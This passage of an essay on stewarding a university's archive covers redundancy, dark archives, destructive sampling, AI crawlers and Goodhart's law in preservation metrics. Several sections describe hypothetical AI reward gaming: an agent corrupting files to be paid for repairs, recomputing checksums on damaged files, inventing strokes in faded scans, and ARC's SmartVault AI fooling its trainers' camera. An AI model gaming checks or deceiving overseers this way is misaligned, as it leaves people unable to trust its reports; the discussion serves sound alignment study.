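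Some objects are useful only as a complete set, like the files of a computer program. If the 100 objects form ten sets of ten and the agent keeps one copy of each object, each set has a 35% chance of surviving complete, so the agent can expect 3.5 complete sets. If it keeps two copies of five of the sets instead, it can expect 4.5. With these chances, keeping two copies of half the sets is better than keeping one copy of them all whenever each set has eight or more objects. The letters are probably not such a set, since a linguist could still learn a lot from nine-tenths of them, though the villagers who want them kept together might disagree.

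If the 10% is the chance that a copy fails in each decade, about 50 of the 100 single copies will be left after 66 years, and the number will keep falling. An agent that keeps two copies of each of 50 objects, and checks and repairs them every year, will still have nearly all 50 objects. The two policies are about equally good for a reader in 2090, and the second is better for anyone later.

The risk of losing everything at once is a weaker reason for duplication. If all 100 single copies are in one building with a 10% chance of burning down, an average of 90 will survive, but there is a 10% chance that none will. The agent can avoid most of that risk by spreading the single copies over ten buildings.

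Objects also differ in size, which makes many of these decisions easy. A thousand copies of the Venera 9 file would take up less space than one uncompressed scan of a letter. Rosenthal estimates that writing a petabyte to one of Amazon's archive services, storing it for ten years and reading it back once would cost just under $160,000. At that rate, a second copy of 40,000 scanned pages, about 4 terabytes, would cost around $640 for the decade. The agent could copy the small items several times without asking anyone what they are worth.

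The agent needs the archivist's help with large data sets. For a 50-terabyte set of sensor readings, it can tell her how much safer it could make the set and ask whether she would give up another set of the same size in exchange. She can answer without putting a value on the readings.

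## Preservation against access

The university could put scans of every letter on tape, lock the tape in a vault and let nobody read it. The scans would be about as safe as the agent could make them, but archivists disagree about whether this would count as preservation.

The Digital Preservation Coalition, a charity that supports libraries and archives, defines digital preservation as the activities "necessary to ensure continued access to digital materials for as long as necessary". By access it means that people can keep using the material with all the authenticity, accuracy and functions its purpose requires. Keitel and Mitcham agree that archives preserve things so that people can access them, but add that access may come later.

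Other keepers protect things by restricting access to them. The Coalition's own glossary includes the dark archive, which is closed to current users but may open after a specified event. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *dark archives* gives the example of journals held by someone other than the publisher in case the publisher stops supplying them. A dim archive admits a few people, such as readers who visit in person.

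These positions are compatible if "continued access" can mean access for somebody in 2090, but they differ on how long a steward may keep people out and for what reasons.

### Whether an object nobody may use has any worth

One argument against closing access to any object is that an object is worth keeping only for what people can do with it. If nobody may do anything with it, it has no worth, and the university has no reason to spend money keeping it.

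The argument works only if nobody may ever use the object. Records closed until 2046 can still be worth a great deal to readers then. One library quoted in the dictionary entry received a large set of administrative records on condition that it keep them in a dark archive for twenty years. Without that promise, the donor might have kept or shredded the records, so later readers may well have gained from the closure.

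A closed copy can also be useful even if nobody ever reads it. Most dark archives hold a spare copy of something people can already use elsewhere, and nobody needs to open the spare unless the public copy disappears. If the public copy is worth 100 units and has a 5% chance of disappearing, a spare that is certain to survive is worth 5 units.

Some people value an object without wanting to use it. The village may want the letters kept together for the ancestors' sake and not care whether anyone reads them.

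The argument is right about the remaining objects, which nobody may use now or later, which back up nothing, and which nobody values for their own sake. An archive can end up with such objects without meaning to. Jaillant, whom the Society of American Archivists quotes, describes archives as large bureaucracies that found it safer to close awkward records than to risk their reputations or a lawsuit. A record closed "until further notice" will stay closed if nobody is responsible for giving that notice. Every closure therefore needs an end date or a triggering event, and a named person to act on it.

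### How access harms objects and how it protects them

Each time a reader unfolds an old letter, the crease weakens a little. A chemist who tests the ink has to remove some of it. Readers can also steal pages or add them. In the 1990s the British con man John Drewe slipped false documents into museum archives in London, including the Tate's, to give fake paintings a convincing history.

Access can also harm the people a record describes. In 2019 IBM released a dataset of a million faces, taken from Flickr photographs whose owners had allowed anyone to reuse them. Weinberg (2025) recalls in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* that few of these people had foreseen facial recognition when they shared their pictures. Heavy use by one visitor can also keep others out of an online collection, because all visitors share the same servers.

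Readers protect collections too. They report damage that might otherwise go unnoticed for years, and a university pays for a collection more willingly when somebody can explain what it is for. Readers also preserve the ability to read it. The last known hieroglyphic inscription dates from AD 394. The carvings stayed in plain view, but nobody could read them again until the 1820s.

Users also make copies. The BBC wiped or threw out many early episodes of *Doctor Who*, but fans had recorded the sound from their televisions. Their tapes preserve the soundtrack of every lost episode.

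A steward that closes a collection has to replace these benefits at its own expense. For example, it must open some of the files on a schedule and pay somebody to learn the old format.

### What copying changes

People can read a scan without handling the original, so copying prevents nearly all the wear that reading causes, though the scanning itself causes some. Altering a downloaded copy also leaves the archive's file unchanged. The altered copy can still circulate, so the archive should publish checksums that let people check whether their copies match its file.

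A copy spares the original from wear only when it contains the information a reader needs. An ordinary scan doesn't reveal the chemistry of the ink, so anyone studying that still needs the original. Use of the copy also puts load on the server, though the university can pay for more machines to spread it.

More copies make private data more likely to leak. Zierau, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Overview of the Digital Preservation Storage Criteria and Usage Guide* that data with 100 copies worldwide may be hard to keep confidential. If each copy has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking in a decade, the chance of a leak is 1% with two copies and 39% with a hundred. The copies that protect the payroll records from fire therefore also endanger the people on the payroll, since a thief needs only one copy. For private data, the agent should make only as many copies as safety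 requires and encrypt those it sends elsewhere.

### Samples that people can use only once

Suppose the university also owns ten grams of ash from an ancient eruption, and every test destroys the ash it measures. Tested now, each gram yields 1 unit of knowledge. In twenty years, with better instruments, each gram would yield 3 units, if the ash is still there and still clean. If p is the chance that it survives, testing everything now scores 10 and waiting scores

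10 × 3 × p = 30p

so waiting wins when p is above one third. A one in three chance of surviving twenty years corresponds to a risk of about 5.3% a year. Few well-run stores are that dangerous, so the agent should usually wait.

Instruments have sometimes improved by much more than a factor of three. Early radiocarbon dating needed several grams of carbon, while the accelerators that laboratories began to use in the late 1970s need about a milligram. An archaeologist who burned a whole wooden spoon to date it in 1955 used up wood that could have supplied hundreds of later samples.

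The agent can make this comparison without knowing what a unit of knowledge is worth, because the unit appears on both sides. It needs only the ratio of later to present results, which a geochemist can estimate without deciding whether the ash matters more than the letters.

The calculation so far treats the tests as separate, but early results can show people what to ask later. Suppose the university tests one gram now and learns that the ash contains two layers, so that later researchers know to test them separately. This raises the later yield from 3 to 3.5 units per gram. With a 90% chance of survival, the plan scores

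1 + 0.9 × 9 × 3.5 = 29.35

compared with 27 for keeping all the ash and 10 for using it all. The early gram pays for itself if it raises the later yield above about 3.21, an improvement of only 7%. It can even change the answer for a badly protected sample. With a 30% chance of survival, using all the ash now scores 10 and keeping it all scores 9, but testing one gram and keeping nine scores 10.45.

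Quasi-option value is usually a reason to leave a thing alone until more information is available. With the ash, some of that information can be obtained only by using part of the ash.

One gram may be enough for this, because researchers will probably learn less about what to ask from a second test than from the first. But if the ash varies from place to place, a single gram could mislead them.

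In 2046 somebody can make the same case for waiting until 2066. If instruments kept improving threefold every twenty years, an agent that always followed the calculation would never let anyone test most of the ash. The university could instead allow each generation to use up to a quarter of what remains. If researchers used the full quarter every twenty years, 2.4 grams would be left after the fifth time. The quarter is arbitrary, but a limit of this kind respects both the duty to later beneficiaries and the claims of people who want an answer in their lifetimes.

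### Sealed Moon dust and stored seeds

The Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil between 1969 and 1972. NASA has given samples to researchers ever since, but it left a few unopened so that later scientists could study them with better instruments. In December 1972 the crew of Apollo 17 hammered a tube into the ground and vacuum-sealed its lower half before leaving the Moon. NASA opened the upper half in 2019 and the sealed half in 2022, after taking X-ray scans to record the undisturbed layers.

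The sealed half held about 800 grams, or 0.2% of everything the astronauts collected, so keeping it closed for 49 years deprived researchers of very little. Meanwhile, they learned from the open samples what to look for. In 2008, for example, a team with more sensitive instruments found traces of water in volcanic glass from the Moon, which scientists had long believed to be almost completely dry. That gave researchers another reason to want gas from a sealed container.

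Seeds die in storage, even in a freezer, and a dead seed can look exactly like a live one. A genebank has to plant some of its seeds to find out whether the rest are alive. Under the genebank standards of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a bank that cannot predict how long its frozen seeds will last should test long-lived species every ten years and short-lived ones at least every five. It should grow a fresh supply when the share that sprouts falls to 85% of its original level, or to a lower threshold for some species.

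Suppose a bank has 2,000 seeds of one kind of barley and plants 100 every ten years to see how many sprout. If it never grew replacements, testing would use up the seeds in 200 years. With 25 seeds per test they would last 800 years, but the bank would learn less each time. If 85 of 100 seeds sprout, the true sprouting rate is probably between 77% and 91%. If 21 of 25 sprout, which is nearly the same proportion, the true rate could be from about 65% to 94%.

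Another way to make a supply last is to test it less often. In 1879 the botanist William Beal buried 20 bottles of seeds in Michigan, intending to dig one up every five years. Later botanists extended the interval to ten years and then to twenty, so an experiment that would have ended around 1980 can now run until 2100. Some seeds from the bottle they dug up in 2021 still sprouted.

Moon dust changes little if nobody touches it, so sealing it does almost no harm. A genebank that sealed its only seeds for 49 years might find them dead. It can grow more from any seeds that are still alive, but NASA cannot replace its dust. The university's letters resemble the dust, since paper in a dry, dark box changes slowly. The sensor data are more like the seeds, because the people who can explain them are retiring, and people find out which notes are missing only by using the data.

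### AI crawlers in libraries and archives

Since late 2024, libraries and archives have complained of large numbers of crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Many seem to collect material for training AI models. Of the 43 institutions that answered Weinberg's survey in April 2025, 39 had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those blamed AI bots. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed archives of free research papers in the same month, and *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports the results. According to Knowledgespeak's *COAR forms task force to address disruptive AI Bots in repositories*, 90% of respondents had frequent visits from aggressive bots, often weekly. Institutions with a bot problem are more likely to answer a survey about bots, so both sets of figures are probably too high for institutions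 in general.

A bot's visit can cost a website more than a person's. People mostly want the same popular pages, which the website can keep ready in a cheap temporary store. Bots also request pages that hardly anyone opens. Weinberg cites a calculation by Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, that bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic.

Crawlers disrupted the public library catalogue at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on and off for several days in a row (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025). According to UNC University Libraries' *Library IT vs. the AI bots*, the crawlers had spent days fetching the same records by different routes, and at least seven people needed almost a full week to work out how to stop them. Stroshane (2026) writes in *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* that the American Library Association is receiving reports of automated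 spam searches. In November, Maimann (2026) reported in *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots, putting public access at risk* that bots were still slowing and crashing academic library sites.

The collections are unharmed. The Scholarly Kitchen (2025) points out that servers go back to normal once a swarm has moved on. The longer-lasting effects come from institutions' defenses.

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary, and Weinberg found that it did not prevent the swarms. Many libraries have therefore installed filters that try to recognise bots. Duke University Libraries found that their websites ran much faster afterwards, but warn that the filter may also block human readers, especially those who use older browsers or have switched off cookies. COAR (2025) says that blocking bots at some repositories has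 also shut out the indexes and directories that help people find papers. COAR's January 2026 guidance, announced in CNI's *Dealing with AI Bots*, concludes that no single measure will solve the problem.

Login screens would be a stronger defence, but Weinberg's respondents were reluctant to use them, partly because they had put their collections online so that anyone could reach them easily. *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) compares such restrictions to enclosure, the fencing off of common land.

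News publishers fear instead that AI companies will get their articles from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of more than a trillion saved web pages. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that The Guardian has limited how software can reach its articles there and that The New York Times blocks the Archive's crawlers altogether. Fortune (2026) reported in April that 241 sites, including 23 news organisations, denied access to the Archive's crawler. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that a separate count by Nieman Lab, a journalism research group at Harvard, found restrictions at more than 340 local news sites.

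A data editor quoted by Nieman Lab wrote of the blocking, "This absolutely sucks. It's also rational." Publishers sell their articles, and a free copy elsewhere may weaken their position in negotiations with AI companies. The digital rights group EFF objects that the blocks could cut off a record that historians and journalists have relied on for decades.

The two newspapers' choices differ in how easily they can be reversed. If an archive has saved an article but restricts access to it, the publisher can lift the restriction later. If the archive never saved the article, and somebody has since edited or deleted it, it is too late to save the original. The Times presumably keeps its own archive, so its articles may well survive, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether one has changed. A local paper that goes bankrupt may leave no copies of its articles.

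A dark archive could address much of both sides' concern. The Internet Archive could save the articles now and open them after perhaps ten years, when they would be worth less to the publisher. Publishers would have to trust the Archive to keep the copies closed until then, and reporters who use the Wayback Machine to check last week's news would still be unable to see these articles. But historians would lose much less than if nobody saved the pages.

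### An enzyme system found in stored DNA

If keepers shut out all machines, they may also prevent discoveries. CRISPR, a system that bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses, is now a tool for editing genes. Japanese researchers noticed its repeating stretches of DNA in 1987 but did not know what they were for. Scientists found an important clue by comparing the pieces of DNA between the repeats with sequences stored in databases, and reported in 2005 that some of them matched viruses.

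In September 2026, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (Anthropic, 2026) announced another find of this kind. Agents running Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had explored DNA datasets. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent spotted CRISPR-like repeats by eye, which led to the discovery of a new enzyme system. The system's function was still unknown at the time of the announcement, so it may turn out to be important or merely a curiosity.

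Credit for the discovery is in dispute. Anthropic writes that Claude made it with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. In October, Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the announcement had proved controversial.

The case supports giving machines access to stored data. The database keepers only had to keep the sequences and let people search them. They did not need to know that the repeats were there or guess that anyone would look for them.

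A steward that helps many people work on the same data will also learn things they have not published. The university's agent, for example, will hear linguists' theories about the script. If it passes one researcher's confidential notes to another, it cannot take them back, so it should keep each reader's questions and notes out of what it tells others. It should also keep a dated log of who deposited or requested what, which could help settle a later argument over who knew something first. The log would reveal what people are working on, so it needs protection too.

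The university can also make machine access more efficient and accurate. In another article, Anthropic describes a test in which AI agents had to fetch data from NCBI Virus, a public database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build reliable datasets, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers added a dedicated retrieval program. The university could offer a similar program for its sensor readings and put the whole catalogue in one file so that crawlers do not have to fetch each record twenty times. Some crawlers will do so anyway, just as bots still crawl Wikipedia's pages although it has offered bulk downloads for years.

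### Access graded by the harm it could do

The university's agent cannot rank its objects, so it cannot reserve the strictest protection for the most important ones. But it can often tell what a kind of access might do to an object and whether anyone could undo it, which is enough for a default policy.

| Possible harm | Examples | Who may have access |
|---|---|---|
| Ends when the access ends | Searching the catalogue, reading a public scan | Anyone, at a limited rate |
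| The agent can repair it | Correcting a catalogue entry | Anyone who gives a name, while the agent keeps the old version |
| Small but permanent each time | Unfolding a letter | People whose question no copy can answer, up to a yearly limit |
| Large and permanent | Using up a sample, publishing private data | Nobody, until a principal agrees |

A crawler that requests every public scan falls in the top row. The agent can slow it down and let human readers go first, but has no reason to ban it. A request to unfold a letter is more serious. If each unfolding has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tearing the crease, ten a year would give a 63% chance of at least one tear within a century, while one a year would give about 10%. The agent should offer a scan first. A scan can't satisfy a descendant who wants to hold a great-grandmother's letter, so that person should get one of the year's unfoldings.

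The policy treats a masterpiece and a shopping list alike, because a crease weakens in the same way whatever is written on the paper. It will therefore protect some worthless things too strictly and waste some readers' time, but a principal can relax the rule for a particular object as soon as somebody gives a good reason.

Refusing access can also do permanent harm, so the agent should grade its refusals in the same way. Suppose a retired technician offers to write down the units missing from the sensor files. Some of the files may record when particular offices were empty, which is private. If the agent makes the technician wait two years for permission, the university may never learn the units. The agent should ask a principal this week and, in the meantime, show the technician the files that raise no privacy problem.

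The policy is weakest where the agent cannot tell what the harm would be. The agent can see that a test will use up a gram of ash, but not whether an unread letter contains a secret. Publishing the scans would give linguists everywhere and their AI models a chance to decipher the script. If they succeeded, everyone would learn the letters' contents at the same moment, and the university could not withdraw them. Keeping the scans closed would protect any secrets but make it less likely that anyone ever reads the letters.

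The agent should refer this conflict to the university, along with any information that would help it decide. The agent can have the paper dated, since letters from 1700 are unlikely to embarrass a living person, though they might still upset a family or reopen a quarrel over land. It can also suggest publishing 400 of the 40,000 letters first. If somebody deciphers those and finds receipts for grain, the university can release more with less worry. If the letters name families who still live in the village, the university can ask the villagers what they want to do while the other 39,600 remain closed.

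## How measures take the place of worth

Once the first 400 scans are public, the agent can count how often people download each letter. The university may then be tempted to protect the most popular letters best and delete the others when the disks fill up. It would be using the download count as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for worth.

A proxy usually gets worse once people rely on it. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens, building on Garrabrant's essay *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

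In the regressional form, a high score is partly luck. The datasets at the top of a download list are probably better than average, but some are there because a popular website happened to link to them.

In the extremal form, the proxy works for ordinary values but fails at extreme ones. Busier servers generally matter to more people, but the busiest server in the university may be repeating the same failed request a thousand times a second.

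In the causal form, somebody raises the proxy without changing worth. Earlier keepers tended to put new boxes around things they cared about, so a new box is a sign of worth. An agent that buys new boxes for everything adds more of these signs without making anything more valuable.

The adversarial form involves somebody with a different goal who changes the proxy. The East Lake County Library in Florida used software that measured how often each book circulated, and the system purged unpopular books automatically, according to EdSurge's *Librarians in Florida Create a Fake Reader to Save Books* (2017). In 2016 two employees invented a reader called Chuck Finley, complete with a false address and driver's license number, the Press Herald reports. Finley borrowed 2,361 books in nine months. CBS News' *Florida Librarians Create Fake Patron To Keep Books* mentions John Steinbeck's *Cannery Row*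 and a children's book called *Why Do My Ears Pop?*

Loans to Finley, an invented patron, raised the library's circulation by 3.9%, according to HeraldNet. The inspector general's office called his library card a false public record and recommended dismissing one of the employees involved. The employee replied that he had only wanted to save books for readers, and that he had saved the county the cost of buying them again. He may have been right about the books, but the county could no longer tell from its loan records whether anyone was reading them.

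Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss the cobra effect. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to claim it. If the university rewarded its agent for every corrupted file it repaired, the agent could earn more by corrupting files and then repairing them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category in this classification is too broad to be useful, and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, because a noisy score is noisy before anyone puts pressure on it. But a steward still has to deal with the noise, and how much harm it does depends on how strictly the steward selects.

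### How far to trust a noisy score

Suppose each item's score M is its worth W plus some noise N that has nothing to do with its worth. Both are normally distributed around zero, with equal variance. Then

E(W | M = m) = m × Var(W) / (Var(W) + Var(N)) = m/2

so an item that scores 4 has an expected worth of 2. Worth and noise have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any score.

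The scores are still useful. If the agent has 10,000 items and can keep only 100, it should keep the 100 with the highest scores. Their worth will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0 for a random hundred and 2.7 for the best hundred by worth. But the agent will save only about 27 of that best hundred.

If the agent has room for 5,000 items and discards only the lower half, it will probably keep all of the best hundred (the average loss is half an item). With this kind of noise, a score can be quite good for choosing what to discard even if it is poor at identifying the best items.

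The results are very different when the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that huge errors are not especially rare. Suppose crawlers have visited 100 of the 10,000 items at random and added between 20 and 1,000 points to the score of each. If the agent keeps the top hundred, it will keep exactly the items that the crawlers visited, and their average worth will be 0. If it keeps the top thousand, the average worth will be about 1.1, so being more selective makes the collection worse.

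*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why normal and heavy-tailed noise have such different effects. With normal noise, a very high score probably comes from fairly high worth and a fairly large error together, because an extreme value of either is so improbable. With heavy-tailed noise, a single enormous error is often the more likely explanation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that if the noise is independent of worth and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected worth of the selected items falls back to the average as the cutoff rises. Their expected worth keeps rising if the noise has a light enough tail and worth has no upper limit.

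In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) ask whether a higher score still indicates more worth among the items that have passed the cutoff. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit. A proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, is safe only for selecting about the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

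These results depend on whether worth or error has the heavier tail. If a few items are worth thousands of times more than the rest and the errors are modest, those items will get most of the top scores, and strict selection will work well. The agent cannot tell from the scores alone which tail is heavier.

The errors may also not be independent of worth. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that people usually worry about proxies that work in familiar conditions and fail in unfamiliar ones, and that such failures are nothing like random noise. For example, hardly anyone downloads pages that nobody can read, so a download count will probably underrate all 40,000 of the university's letters.

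### What loans predict

In 1961 Herman Fussler and Julian Simon published a study of whether research libraries could predict which books people would use. They analysed the University of Chicago's books on economics and on Germanic languages and literature, with some data from other libraries. Past use over a long enough period was by far the best predictor, according to Logsdon's review, *Use of Books* (1962). If Chicago used at least twenty years of records to choose a quarter of these books for storage, the stored books would account for only 1% of use, and readers would want the average stored book about once a century. Choosing by age and language worked less well, especially for the Germanic books, where the stored quarter would account for 12% of use.

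A library with 100,000 books that are each wanted once a century would still get about a thousand requests for them every year. Fussler and Simon proposed moving books to cheaper shelves, so when a prediction was wrong, a reader would have to wait. If an agent deleted the books instead, the same mistakes would be permanent.

A better-known study at the University of Pittsburgh, which Allen Kent and colleagues published in 1979, followed about 37,000 books that one library acquired in 1969. Nobody borrowed 39.8% of them, or about 14,700 books, in the first six years. The researchers estimated that each of these had a one in fifty chance of ever being borrowed, which means nearly 300 would eventually be borrowed. Results from individual libraries vary widely, but The Scholarly Kitchen (2016) points out that the average of some later figures is very close to Pittsburgh's.

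People also read books in the library without borrowing them, so the Pittsburgh researchers looked at the books readers left on tables on 30 randomly chosen days. Readers had borrowed 75% of these books before or during the experiment, and borrowed another 3% in the following year. The researchers concluded that loans were a good enough guide to whether anyone used a book at all.

Selth, Koller and Briscoe (1992), in *The Use of Books within the Library*, argue that this test covered the wrong books. A library deciding what to discard needs to know how many of its unborrowed books people read. Their own library, at the University of California, Riverside, could find out because for seven years its staff had stamped a red date in every book they found on a table or beside a photocopier. Selth and colleagues checked 13,029 volumes, one in a hundred.

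Readers had also borrowed 70% of the monographs (books other than periodicals) that had a red stamp, which is close to Pittsburgh's figure. But 21% of the monographs that nobody had borrowed had a red stamp. A million-volume library that discarded everything unborrowed would throw out at least 112,000 volumes that people had used in those seven years.

Even this figure is probably too low, because many readers put books back on the shelf. In an earlier study, a librarian placed slips in books so that anyone who opened one would disturb the slip. Of 1,184 volumes with missing or disturbed slips, only 62 had been left out on a table. Some of those readers may have only glanced at a page, so the slips may overstate serious reading as much as the stamps understate it.

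The university can conclude from these studies that past use is good evidence of ordinary demand over the next few years. It is poor evidence about slow discoveries like the Venera 9 photographs. The borrowers in these studies also had no reason to manipulate the figures, whereas the staff at East Lake had one once they knew what the software did to unpopular books.

### Downloads and citations

People download many datasets that they never use. *Real-World Recommender Systems for Academia* (2017) describes a dataset from a system called Docear. In two and a half years, 31 researchers asked to download it, and as far as its creators knew, none of them published any results from it. The most popular datasets can have both many downloads and many mentions in papers. Researchers downloaded MovieLens, a set of film ratings from a larger system, 140,000 times in 2014, and Google Scholar listed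 10,600 papers that mentioned it, according to the same paper.

Citations seem closer to real use, but they are hard to count. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing, notes that there are few direct ways to measure dataset use, so it counts citations of the papers that introduced the datasets. Of the 423 datasets, 37 had no such paper. A researcher can also cite a paper without using its data, or use the data without citing anything. *Research Data in Scientific Publications* (2025) reports earlier findings that informal mentions are more common than formal citations, and that researchers tend to reuse their own data.

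In *Measuring research data reuse in scholarly publications using generative artificial intelligence*, Cadwallader, Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues (2026) examined how much data reuse citation counts miss. They used a language model to identify reuse in 4,475 articles that the publisher PLOS brought out in early 2024, and found it in 43% of them. Studies based on citations had implied 9% to 16%, while in surveys more than half of researchers reported reusing data. On 296 other articles, the model's first attempt agreed with human annotators 79% of the time. The model missed reuse more often than it reported reuse that had not occurred, so the real figure is probably above 43%. It tended to miss cases like a public reference genome that a laboratory had built into its own software.

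Different counting methods also find different references. For the German repository RADAR, *How are research data referenced?* (2025) found 369 references in Google Scholar and 292 in another index, with little overlap. Researchers who had no part in creating the data had referenced only 21 datasets, or 1.3% of the total.

Citation counts also depend on the customs of each field. According to *Analyzing data citation practices using the Data Citation Index* (2015), 94% of the records from PANGAEA, an archive of earth and environmental data, had no citations, compared with 8% of those from the Crystallography Open Database. An agent that discarded uncited data would have destroyed nearly all of the first archive and little of the second, even though the difference in citations doesn't establish that the PANGAEA data is worth less.

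Even a prize awarded by experts does not reliably predict how often a dataset will be reused. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reviewed 204 papers on how people learn with computers. Two datasets that had won a prize in the field were each used six times, but another winner was used only once.

Poor descriptions can make these measures misleading. Ebanks and Jain (2026), in *Geospatial Metadata Improves Discoverability by Connecting Datasets Across Scientific Disciplines*, examined 102,650 datasets in the Harvard Dataverse, a large public repository. They found no citations for 59.4% of them. Only 8.7% came with a README file and 5.8% with a codebook, the documents a stranger would use to understand the data. Datasets with more missing information tended to have fewer citations, though the correlation was weak to moderate (−0.16 to −0.32, depending on the method). Ebanks and Jain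 caution that careless researchers may produce both worse descriptions and worse data.

Suppose part of the correlation between good descriptions and use comes from the descriptions themselves. An archive has 100 well-described datasets and 100 badly described ones, all equally valuable. In ten years, people find and use half of the first group and a tenth of the second. If the agent then deletes everything unused, it keeps 50 well-described datasets and 10 badly described ones. The next steward will see that five-sixths of the surviving datasets have good descriptions, and may conclude that a good description is a sign of worth. If the agent also spends its time improving the descriptions of datasets that people already use, the gap will widen.

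### Scores that do not depend on use

An agent could avoid this trap by ignoring readers and scoring the objects themselves.

An agent that cannot judge worth could rank items by rarity, since nobody can replace the only copy of a letter. But a damaged copy of a common file differs from every other copy, so a program that compares files may classify it as unique and protect it. An agent that earned points for holding unique items would also have a reason not to send anyone copies of them.

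Another possible score is the share of files that pass a fixity check. If 12 files out of 12,000 fail, the pass rate is 99.9%. The agent can raise it to 100% by finding good copies of the 12 files, which is hard, or by deleting them. It could also calculate new checksums from the damaged files, after which all 12,000 would pass. (The mean time to data loss is even easier to improve on paper, because it depends on assumptions that somebody chooses.)

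An agent trying to lower the collection's average on format-risk scores like NARA's could convert every spreadsheet to a page image. The score would improve, but the rainfall spreadsheet would lose its formulas.

A language model's rating of an object depends on what people have written about similar things and on how someone has described the object. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains how such a rating can go wrong. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that learns to rate answers may give credit for length itself, and anyone who selects answers by its ratings will get longer answers that are no better. Depositors who know that a model decides what to keep could similarly pad their descriptions to get higher ratings.

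Ebanks and Jain trained a small model to generate keywords for datasets, then used the same model to judge whether its keywords were related to the ones depositors had chosen. A high score is weak evidence when a model is judging its own output.

Kwa and colleagues examined two models that rate texts. The ratings looked mostly light-tailed, which encouragingly suggests that their errors were also light-tailed. But those models are from 2024 or earlier, and Kwa and colleagues thought the errors were probably not independent of quality.

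### The diamond in the SmartVault

In each of these cases, someone could find out that the score was wrong by looking at the objects. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a thought experiment called the SmartVault to explore what happens when people cannot check.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and traps too complicated for people to follow. Its trainers run simulated burglaries and reward the AI if the camera shows the diamond at the end of each one. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera and leaves with the real one, the trainers still see a diamond and give the reward. This strengthens whatever the AI did to let the theft happen, so after enough training the AI may put up the photograph itself.

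An agent that already cared about the diamond would gain nothing from the photograph, for the same reason it would gain nothing from wireheading. But the SmartVault's AI gets its goal from training, which rewards a diamond that only looks safe as much as one that is safe.

The AI's world model may well represent the fact that the diamond is gone. ARC studies how people could get an AI to report such facts, a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They could add a second output, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions like "Is the diamond in the vault?" Ideally, the reporter would become a direct translator, which reports what the AI's world model contains. But it might become a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the camera would believe. Both would get full marks in training if the trainers graded every answer correctly, but if the trainers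 were ever fooled, the human simulator would score higher because it would make the same mistake.

ARC considered about a dozen solutions and found objections to all of them. An expert could stage burglaries that fool other people and label them correctly. But the reporter might learn to simulate the expert, who cannot stage tricks she doesn't understand. Trainers could favour simpler reporters, since looking up where the diamond is should be simpler than simulating a human mind. This fails if the AI represents the vault as billions of particles and the reporter has to work out which of them make up the diamond.

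Trainers could also connect the reporter to a completely different AI. If the reporter still gives sensible answers, it is probably simulating a human, much as someone who claims to translate Chinese but translates Klingon just as fluently is probably making it up. But a reporter could pass this test by learning to give confused answers whenever the AI is unfamiliar.

In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the problem as unsolved in the worst case and offered up to $50,000 for new strategies. It added that the worst cases might never come up in practice. In the hardest of them, an AI has tampered with the cameras so thoroughly that nothing people do afterwards would reveal the tampering. ARC suspected that better training data would not be enough, because no set of examples can separate two reporters that answer every example in the same way. It suspected that trainers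 would need to reward something about the AI's internal structure.

The university could accidentally create a small version of the SmartVault problem by rewarding the agent for clear scans. The agent could make a faded page look clearer by filling in the missing strokes with plausible signs. Since nobody can read the script, the staff would probably prefer the result to an accurate scan. They could detect the change by comparing the scan with the original paper, if the university still has it, but not by looking more carefully at the scan alone.

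### Remedies and what they cost

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers some distortion unavoidable whenever people use metrics. The university can still limit the damage.

One way to keep a measure from taking the place of worth is to use it as an alarm instead of a target. When the number changes, somebody looks into it, but nobody is rewarded for changing it. If downloads of the sensor data fall to zero, the link may be broken, and if they rise a hundredfold, the cause is probably a crawler. At ten minutes each, checking 50 alarms a week would take more than a working day of staff time. Alarms also miss damage that leaves the number unchanged, and if the university starts to judge its agent by how few alarms go off, the number of alarms becomes a target.

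Using several measures reduces the noise if their errors are independent. In the earlier example with normal noise, an item's expected worth was half its score. With two equally noisy scores it is two-thirds of their average, and with ten it is ten-elevenths. But downloads, citations and reviews all depend on whether people can find the item, so ten such scores could share one large error. The agent can learn more from disagreements between measures. It should show a person any letter that nobody downloads but a linguist has singled out, and any file with a million downloads and no citations.

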